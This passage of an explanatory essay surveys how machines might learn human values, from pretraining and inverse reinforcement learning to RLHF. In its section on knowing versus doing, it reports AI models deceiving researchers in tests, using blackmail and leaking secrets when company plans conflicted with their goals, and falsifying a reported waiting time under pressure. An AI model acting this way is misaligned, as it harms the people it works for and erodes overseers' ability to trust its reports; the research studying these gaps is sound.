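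Language models learn from stories, laws, newspapers and many other texts together. Their first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, is by far the biggest attempt to learn from human artefacts. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

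Predicting the next word well in "He took the money from the till, and when his sister found out she was" requires some information about how people react to theft. Suppose that in texts like this one the next word is "furious" 70% of the time, "sad" 20% and "impressed" 10%. A model gets the lowest possible average penalty, 0.80, by assigning exactly those probabilities. If it assigned 78% to "furious", 21% to "sad" and only 1% to "impressed", its average penalty would rise to 0.95.

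The training therefore rewards knowing how people react, including the sisters who are impressed, but not taking the right side. A model that always predicted that burglars would repent would be bad at predicting novels about burglars. At this stage, the model learns about people's values the way an anthropologist might know the rules of a village without living by them.

In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, training a language model on text is closer to copying than to inferring a reward. The model learns what writers tend to write next, and the procedure does not produce a reward function for anyone. The model may still need to learn about people's motives to do this well, since it is hard to predict what a jealous character will say without representing jealousy somehow. But whether the finished system uses that knowledge when it acts depends on later stages of training, in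 which developers reward some kinds of answers over others. In earlier work on small open models, Orion Reblitz-Richardson of Distiller Labs found that a broad understanding of morality forms during pretraining, while the decision to refuse a request draws on only a narrow part of it, concerned with harm.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

People have the same gap between their moral opinions and their behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points to research in which people's moral opinions about eating meat correlate only weakly with what they eat. For a similar reason, it warns against judging AI agents by their answers to questionnaires. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably trained on many texts about why lying is wrong, but OpenAI held it back after it tried to deceive researchers in tests.

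*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes three questions a model can answer about the same situation: whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. A model can draw on its pretraining data to answer the first two. To answer the third, it has to predict its own behaviour, and even sincere people can be wrong about what they would do.

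Some experiments therefore put models in a position to act. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues placed models from several developers in a made-up company, with access to email and confidential information. When the company's plans conflicted with the models' original goals, some models from every developer used blackmail or leaked secrets. According to the survey, these models did well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement.

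*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap more directly by comparing what a model does with what the same model considers right. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average waiting time in the emergency room, which was 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is under 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model says what Dana should do in one conversation, then takes Dana's role in a separate conversation and picks an option.

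OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it usually did what it had judged wrong. Part of this gap between judgment and action could come from the format, because the model could reason before judging but had to act at once, with a single letter. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson repeated each scenario without the pressure, and the gap was smaller.

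The most useful comparison for pretraining is between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3, which started from the same pretrained Llama model but received different further training. The test detected the gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not in Tulu 3. Both models had learned from the same pretraining texts, so those texts alone can't explain the difference. All the models in the study are small, and much larger ones might behave differently.

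When the models reasoned about the stakes before acting, OLMo-3 and Llama moved back towards their own judgement. But reasoning seemed to strengthen the models' regard for the written rule more than for the people the rule was meant to protect. In scenarios where following an approval procedure would hurt someone who wasn't there, OLMo-3 still moved towards the procedure. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make machines good by teaching them the law, because such a machine protects people only as well as the law does.

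Estimates of the gap vary a lot with the method. Reblitz-Richardson reports that in a 2025 experiment by Strakhov and Claude (Anthropic's model), nine models reversed 47.6% of 351 choices when they moved from discussing a dilemma to acting in it. The experiment took only one answer in each condition, at a setting that makes answers vary, so chance probably caused some of the reversals. It also counted changes for the better as well as for the worse.

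Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked at values more broadly in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. Each action expressed a different value from a standard list of ten, such as security, tradition or benevolence. To test whether models could recognise these values, the researchers named one and asked for the matching action. Four leading models were right 88.7% of the time on average, close to the 91.3% that two experts scored on a sample of 50 questions.

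The researchers then gave ten models a questionnaire about their own values and compared the answers with the actions the models chose when nobody named a value. The correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but choosing an action from a list is still answering a question. Someone might also value power in general but not want it to decide a quarrel with their sister, and that wouldn't make them inconsistent.

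The models' choices were far more alike than people's were, which may matter more for Russell's programme than the previous result. The choices of every pair of the ten models correlated at 0.99 or more, although five models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average of the human participants, but correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models seem to have learned what people value on average, which is a good general prior but describes almost no individual well.

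### From screenshots to a person

To refine that prior, a machine needs records of one person's life, which most office workers produce all day. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads emails or screenshots and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score. From an invitation on the screen, it might conclude that the user has a friend's wedding to attend, with a confidence of 1.0, and needs to rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. When new data arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them. After it saw Shaikh reading ice cream recipes while writing, and later sending them to a colleague during a meeting, it raised from 0.6 to 1.0 its confidence that ice cream recipes regularly distract him.

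In the first test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. In the second, five people let it watch their screens for five days. The researchers used the Brier score to measure calibration, or how well the confidence scores matched the truth. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false, so lower is better. A statement made with 0.8 confidence scores 0.04 if true and 0.64 if false.

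| Evidence | Participants | Statements judged accurate | Brier score | Brier score if every confidence equalled the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 18 | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screenshots | 5 | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues describe both results as well calibrated, but the last column, which follows from the accuracy figures, suggests that this is too generous. With emails, the confidence scores were barely better than giving every statement the same 76%. With screenshots, they were worse than giving every statement 50%, which always scores 0.25. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements. This is safer than overconfidence, since an underconfident machine will ask questions, but it isn't the well-measured uncertainty that Russell's second principle calls for. In the email results, however, every statement given full confidence was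 correct.

A system can also be accurate by making trivial statements. But some of this system's statements were not trivial. It inferred that one participant was unhappy at work and that another put messages from an academic adviser ahead of everyone else's, and both participants agreed. Other statements were wrong because an inbox mostly records other people's behaviour. When one participant received a phishing email, the system inferred with fairly high confidence that its contents reflected the participant's own interests. Anyone who can email you can therefore try to change what such a system infers you want.

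### Letting people correct the machine

The same group then looked for people's larger aims. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built Tempo, which groups what happens on the screen into actions, actions into activities, and activities into "strivings", a term from psychology for goals that people keep returning to. Someone who looks up flat prices in another city and reads about its schools is probably planning to move. They may want a stable home for a growing family or to leave a place where they no longer belong, and the researchers doubt that more screenshots would show which.

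Tempo therefore asks people to describe their circumstances at the start, and lets them rewrite, merge or delete what it infers. It keeps their wording and uses it to constrain later inferences. When Sapkota saw that Tempo had misclassified his administrative messages as community building, he removed that activity, and Tempo reorganised the goals above it.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated 80% of the goals it inferred positively for accuracy, with an average of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to +3. A version that relied on observation alone, without the self-descriptions or the intermediate levels, scored almost the same, at 79%. The self-descriptions, which came from a few questions, made more difference to whether the goals reflected people's priorities rather than what they happened to have done. Participants rated 87% of goals positively on this with the descriptions and 73%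 without. The evaluation didn't test whether Tempo's confidence was calibrated.

These ratings probably make the system look better than it is. Sapkota and colleagues mention the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions of their personality as uniquely true of them, and saw several participants accept goals without checking the evidence. The study could have measured the size of this effect by also asking participants to rate goals inferred for a stranger. Some participants also behaved differently because the system was monitoring them. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so Tempo was partly learning what they wanted it to see.

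### Privacy

If a system can infer that you are unhappy in your job, that information is useful to you but possibly more useful to your employer. Shaikh and colleagues included a filter that tries to predict which information a user would not expect the system to keep. In the email study, participants still objected to 7 of 180 statements on privacy grounds. One was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. In the screen study, the filter wrongly treated a sensitive subject as acceptable to record because a participant had discussed it with other people.

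The researchers mainly reply that these models should run on the user's own computer, or on servers the user controls, and that users should be able to edit or delete what the models contain. This would keep the data away from advertisers, but it would not protect the friends, who never consented, and would do little for someone whose employer owns the laptop. Taking part also required trust in the researchers. One participant said that without knowing them, "I would never install this thing".

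The reply is also hard to put into practice. Tempo stored its screenshots on participants' own machines but sent them to Google's Gemini model for analysis, under a university contract that forbids Google to train on them. A local filter deleted images containing things like card numbers. Participants could also pause the recording or exclude particular applications, but they had to remember to do so, and at least one forgot that Tempo was running. Sapkota and colleagues accept that the finished list of goals may be more sensitive than any screenshot, and recommend protecting it like a password.

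### Who is missing from the record

Tempo's goals leaned towards work because people mostly used their computers for work. Participants said their health and relationships were central to their lives, but little of either appeared on the screen. The written record has similar gaps. It over-represents people who could write, had time to, and wrote in a language and place where somebody kept the result. Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, for instance, all come from people who asked strangers on Reddit for advice.

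Some people appear in historical records only in what others wrote about them. The owner of an American cotton plantation may have recorded in his account book what an enslaved woman cost and how much she picked. The book is good evidence of what he wanted. If she ran away, he might put a notice in the newspaper, which could be the only surviving evidence of what she wanted. A machine could learn a lot from the notice, but only by separating what she did from how he described it. If it learned from the notice's tone, or from the law he relied on, it would learn to favour what he wanted over what she wanted.

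Giving more weight to texts from under-represented groups partly corrects the imbalance. If a group makes up 10% of the population but wrote 1% of the texts, each of its texts can count about ten times as much as an average one. But the few members who wrote then represent the whole group, and they may have been the richest or the angriest. Weighting can't help if the group left no texts at all.

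Shah and colleagues' robot walked through the far-away vase because it treated a lack of evidence as a sign that nobody cared. A machine on Russell's model should do better, because it uses its prior when it has no evidence about a person. But if that prior came from books and websites, the machine will predict that people who left no record want roughly what the people who wrote things down wanted, and its records will contain nothing to correct the mistake.

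## Can behaviour alone show what people value?

Even a machine that knew everything a person does and says might not know what the person values, for two reasons. First, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake. Second, people do make mistakes, and the machine has to distinguish these from preferences.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

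In the garden, Alice's detour fitted a trampling penalty of 3 as well as one of 300. It also fitted a reward of zero everywhere, which made every route equally good. The zero reward explains her behaviour only if the machine assumes that she always acts optimally. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent chooses at random when every route is equally good, so a machine that observes her taking the detour on four mornings out of five can soon rule out the zero reward.

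Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which route is best, so Alice's choice of route does not reveal the scale of her rewards. This ambiguity is harmless while the machine works for Alice alone, because it only has to compare her options. It would matter if the machine had to weigh her wishes against her neighbour's.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It pays an agent for arriving somewhere and takes the payment back when the agent leaves. If Φ(s) is the payment attached to state s, the new reward is

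r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and E means the average over the states that action a could lead to. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out a result that the economists Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002: two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ by payments of this kind. However long the machine watches, it cannot choose between them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour also reveals nothing about rewards in situations the person never gets into.

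Shaping does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaped reward ranks every possible policy in the same order as the original. The only other changes that always preserve this order are multiplying the reward by a positive constant and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

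A machine that learns rewards from behaviour can go badly wrong in a new environment. Suppose Alice can get from her back door to the street by turning left through the greenhouse or right along the wall. For her, turning left has a reward of −1 and leaving the greenhouse another −1, while the wall route has a reward of −3, so she goes left. The machine instead infers +4 for turning left and −6 for leaving the greenhouse. The total is still −2, so nothing she does in this garden can expose the error. Then the gardener re-lays the left-hand path so that it leads to the compost heap, and getting from there to the street has a reward of −3. Alice now goes right, because going left would total −4. The machine goes left, because it calculates a total of 4 − 3 = +1 now that the route no longer includes the −6 for leaving the greenhouse.

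Watching Alice in the altered garden would correct this, which is why demonstrations from several different environments help. Without them, somebody has to add an assumption. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state beforehand. In a well-known study of bus maintenance that Kang describes, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a constraint to pick one of the rewards that fit, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. These assumptions are harmless for describing what Alice does now, but a wrong one can still send the machine to the compost heap.

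Some methods try to separate the reward from the shaping automatically. Kang finds that a popular one from 2017, adversarial IRL, recovers the reward only when four conditions all hold. The reward must depend on the state and not on the action, each action must have only one possible result, the data must cover a well-connected set of states, and training must reach its exact optimum.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that preserves how players respond to each other, rather than the exact reward. Even such a reward can be impossible to find if the machine sees just one fixed pair of strategies.

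All these results assume that the machine knows how people turn rewards into choices. But Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of this would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

### The losing chess player

Russell describes a chess player whose blunder leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational could wrongly conclude that she wanted to lose, and then try to help her do so.

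The Boltzmann rule allows for only occasional mistakes. Suppose the machine starts by assigning a 99.9% probability that the player wants to win. It sets β = 1 and observes her in two positions, each with one good move and one blunder. The good move is worth 6 more than the blunder to someone who wants to win, and 6 less to someone who wants to lose. One blunder lowers the probability that she wants to win to 71%, and a second lowers it to 0.6%.

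Good moves in other positions would raise the probability again. But beginners often repeat the same kind of mistake, such as overlooking a bishop on the far side of the board. If the reward function can depend on the position, the machine may infer that she wants to win except when a bishop is on the far side of the board.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

In their 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong asked what a machine could infer about a person's reward function without knowing how rational that person was.

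They begin by assuming that the machine has the person's complete policy, which is more than it could ever have in practice. For the chess player, this is the move she would make in every possible position, so the machine can learn nothing new by watching her play.

They then treat the policy π as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R:

p(R) = π.

The planner describes how a person turns what they want into what they do, including the effects of skill, bias and forgetfulness. Formally, it can be any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The player's true pair might be a reward for winning and a planner that looks two moves ahead and overlooks bishops.

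Their remaining premise is that the machine can test a pair of planner and reward function only by checking whether it produces the player's policy, π. Every reward function passes this test when paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. So even the player's complete policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

The first three pairs in this table can be made to fit any behaviour. The last two are the player's true pair and its mirror image.

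| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for each move she would make, 0 for any other | Play exactly as she does, blunders included |
| Makes her moves whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the lowest reward | −1 for each move she would make, 0 for any other | Make any move except hers |
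| Looks two moves ahead and overlooks bishops | Winning | Play to win |
| The same, but reverses the sign of the reward first | Losing | Play to lose |

The machine also can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be.

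### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem of inferring values from behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy is a million bits long. The short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" produces her policy from any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Each of the three made-to-fit pairs consists of her policy and another short instruction, so none is much longer than a million bits. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit, at least in a programming language that can express these instructions briefly.

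Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the true pair is more complex because, unlike the policy, it records which of her moves were mistakes and how bad they were. To show how intricate such judgments are, they mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would need to include the size of the effect for each.

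They present this last step as an argument, not a proof, and a lot depends on it. If people's brains really do work by applying a planner to a reward, the true pair might be the shortest description of the policy, perhaps a hundred bits shorter than the made-to-fit pairs. A common way of favouring simplicity halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so the true pair would then be far more probable than those pairs. But simplicity could still hardly distinguish the true pair from its mirror image, in which the person values the exact opposite, because a program that picks the smallest number is no longer than one that picks the largest.

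### Asking her

If the player tells the machine that she wants to win, her statement is evidence only if the machine assumes that people usually try to say what they want. This assumption is sensible, but the designers have to supply it. What she says is part of her policy, so a planner that fits the policy has to produce her words as well as her moves. On the mirror-image explanation, she wants to lose, and she chooses both her words and her moves in exactly the wrong way to do so.

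People also have trouble saying which of their choices are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. A machine that relied on what people say about which of their choices are rational could therefore get different results depending on whom those people had just talked to.

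### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem, but thought researchers had made very little progress on it in general.

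He argues that ordinary machine learning improves a model by making it predict better, but a perfect model of the chess player would only play as badly as she does. To play better on her behalf, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which specifies the parts of her behaviour to leave out. Prediction cannot test that model, because all the pairs in the table predict her moves perfectly. Asking what her brain is optimising in some deeper sense would not help either. Christiano thought the likeliest principled answer was something like reproductive success, which is not what this research is trying to learn.

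He accepted that inferring goals works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubted it would work for designing a city.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong explain this by saying that people share normative assumptions about how behaviour relates to what a person values. These assumptions cannot be derived from behaviour. For example, nearly everyone who sees a chess player blunder assumes that the player wants to win. The practical question is how to give a machine enough of these assumptions.

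### Describing the mistakes

Researchers can write particular mistakes into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

Suppose k is 1, and someone values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. When they set out, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The doughnut is then worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal 10/6 = 1.7, so they head for the café. When they reach the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut is worth its full 6 and the meal, now two steps away, only 10/3 = 3.3, so they stop for a doughnut. Someone who foresaw this might have taken a longer route that avoided the shop.

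The program infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, a person ended up with doughnuts on two trips and at the café on one, and the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The program can also account for the possibility that someone walking towards a closed noodle shop wants noodles and does not know it is closed.

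The researchers then showed 120 people similar routes, along with earlier trips to the café. Participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation, both for the person who gave in and for the one who took the long way round. This suggests that the program's assumptions resemble people's. It doesn't show that either set of assumptions is right, since nobody had walked these routes.

A machine of this kind can correct only for the mistakes on its list, and assuming the wrong mistake may be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that considered only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing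 late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

The model may not need to be exact, though. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming Boltzmann rationality for a demonstrator with a systematic bias made inference much worse. In many cases, a machine that assumed the right type of bias did much better, even when it had the strength wrong. For example, a machine that knew the person was short-sighted could misjudge how short-sighted and still infer the reward fairly well.

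### Learning the mistakes

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem meant that they had to make some assumption, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also gave the machine the true reward for some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that people are not too far from rational, so the machine started with a planner trained to act optimally and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

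The planner was a neural network that took in a map and a reward function and produced a policy. Once the network had learned how a demonstrator plans, the program searched for the reward that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. The researchers tested this on 8,000 demonstrations in small gridworlds, with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. These were an optimal planner, five biased planners, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, and the same six planners with random errors added. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine could earn by acting on the reward it had inferred, averaged from the paper's results.

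| Method | No random errors | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

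Learning the planner clearly beat both fixed assumptions on average. The fifth row illustrates the theorem, since the inferred rewards were almost useless without known rewards or a near-rational starting point.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because a neural network plans only approximately. When demonstrators made no random errors, an exact planner that wrongly assumed near-optimal behaviour did better than either learned planner. Better networks might remove that disadvantage. It is less clear what to do about the assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, which the researchers call strong, since someone who plans carefully with money may still plan badly for deadlines. The demonstrators were also all simulated, and a machine that observes real people can never be trained on their true reward functions.

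### Supplying the assumptions

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of normative assumptions that designers could supply. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern conflicts within a person, such as the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes, or that a machine should disregard unconscious prejudices. Many are so obvious that programmers may build them in without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too complex to write by hand, and they expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the machine does, and revise them.

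They warn that the machine is not yet aligned while this is going on, and that it is learning people's weaknesses as well as their values. They illustrate this with a simulated website that recommends one of 1,000 new videos each day. Each video has five features that appeal to a user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that work on their irrationalities. The probability that the user watches to the end is

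exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video and the user's irrationalities. Only a good match with preferences benefits the user.

A system that knew both and tried to get users to finish videos succeeded about 77% of the time. On average, each recommendation left users 2.4 units worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video closest to their preferences got them to finish only 46% of the time, but left them about 3 units better off.

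Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly rather than infer them from biases and behaviour, which would rule out much of what Evans and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues, were trying to do. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because the harm came from a system that used its knowledge to get videos watched. A system designed to help could use the same knowledge to leave out the cliffhangers. The warning applies best to a machine whose goal is still wrong while it learns, which is the situation they expect during development.

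### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies whenever actions vary continuously, as when someone turns a steering wheel. However close the model is to the real person, one can construct a case where the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value. But the construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which would be a strange coincidence in practice.

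The encouraging result requires the probability of each action to respond to the reward in a well-behaved way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the model is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward.

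Hong and colleagues used a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad to test how errors in a model of human behaviour affect what can be inferred about people's goals. Ten people played it, and many crashed before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then inferred the pad's position from the program's behaviour. They did this with a series of models of how the player behaves, from one that assumed near-optimal play to one that matched the imitation exactly. The estimates of the pad's position improved as the models became more accurate, and no small error in a model led to a large error in the estimate.

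Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does under the Boltzmann rule, even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce a distance close to 1 between the inferred reward and the true one.

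This could happen with someone who barely cares which drink they get. At β = 1, a person who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time. They rank the drinks in opposite orders, but a model that is wrong by half a percentage point can mistake one for the other. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because giving either of them the wrong drink would do very little harm.

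Their result about discounting is more worrying. If the machine assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the distance can be 0.5 or more, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. Shaping helps to explain why. Suppose that Alice gets a reward of 900 for entering the greenhouse and a reward of −1,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.9, the visit is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she is indifferent to going in. At γ = 0.91, the visit would be worth −10. A machine that assumes 0.91 and sees that she is indifferent must infer a different reward, and larger rewards and penalties would make the error larger. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a machine is unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right. A wrong model of how the environment works causes similar problems.

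By contrast, a wrong value of β does no lasting damage if the machine knows the whole policy, because it only rescales the reward. (This fails if something else has already fixed the scale, as the penalty of 1 for each step did in Alice's garden.)

Hong and colleagues also studied wrong discount factors, and found that a small error leads to a correspondingly small difference in behaviour, and so to a limited error in the inferred reward. Their results differ from Skalse and Abate's because they assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the ambiguity that shaping creates. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They allow every possible reward function, including ones with enormous rewards that cancel out, which few people are likely to have. They suggest that excluding such functions might avoid some of their results, but the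 designers would have to be sure that they hadn't excluded the true one.

Approximate models therefore seem good enough when designers already know most of what a person wants and the machine has only a few details to fill in. In the landing game, the researchers had already assumed that the players wanted to land on the pad, so the only unknown was its position.

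## Is it better to watch people or to ask them?

If the researchers had asked the ten people who played the landing game where they were trying to land, any of them could have pointed to the pad. The theorem that behaviour cannot settle what someone values still applies to asking, because an answer is behaviour too. But asking lets people judge things they could never do themselves, such as a backflip, which few people can do but nearly everyone can recognise.

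### Turning comparisons into a reward

The usual way to ask is to show someone two outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot, and have them pick the better one. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns these choices into a reward function r:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. The difference between the two rewards determines how often people prefer one output to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

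Suppose a rater compares drafts of a condolence letter. The rater picks draft A over draft B four times in five, which gives odds of 4 to 1, so r(A) − r(B) = ln 4 = 1.39. The rater picks draft B over draft C three times in four, so r(B) − r(C) = ln 3 = 1.10. The formula then predicts that the rater would pick A over C with odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If the rater picked A over C only 70% of the time, no three values of r would fit all the choices.

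A chatbot can produce far more answers than anyone could rate, so developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to give a number to any output. In training, a rater chooses between two outputs, A and B. The penalty is −log p, as in pretraining, but p is now the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, it predicts that the rater will pick A with probability 0.73. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

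Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2015 that inferring goals from behaviour was still an unsolved problem, helped make this method practical two years later. In one experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), paid raters watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them. The robot kept training on the current reward model while the program sent the raters new clips of its latest behaviour.

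With 700 comparisons per task, robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the program learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The raters saw less than 1% of what the programs did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

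The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do one backflip after another, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated this with a human body, and it is hard to see how anyone would write a reward function for it.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is much better than the other, but people sometimes press the wrong button anyway. The researchers therefore adjusted the formula by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

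The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When they all came from the start of training, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early play. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### How developers use feedback now

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes how developers usually train a language model after pretraining. Developers first train the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. This is called supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning. They then use comparisons between answers, either to train a reward model for RLHF or in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that preferred answers become more probable relative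 to rejected ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers don't need anyone's opinion.

The rater can also be another language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a written list of principles. This is much cheaper than paying people, and a model doesn't get tired. But its judgments are only indirect evidence of what people want, since it learned to judge from human writing and usually from earlier human ratings. Leading companies publish little about how they combine human and AI feedback.

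### Every piece of evidence as a choice

A rater's click and a basket of apples seem to be very different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set of options, C. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

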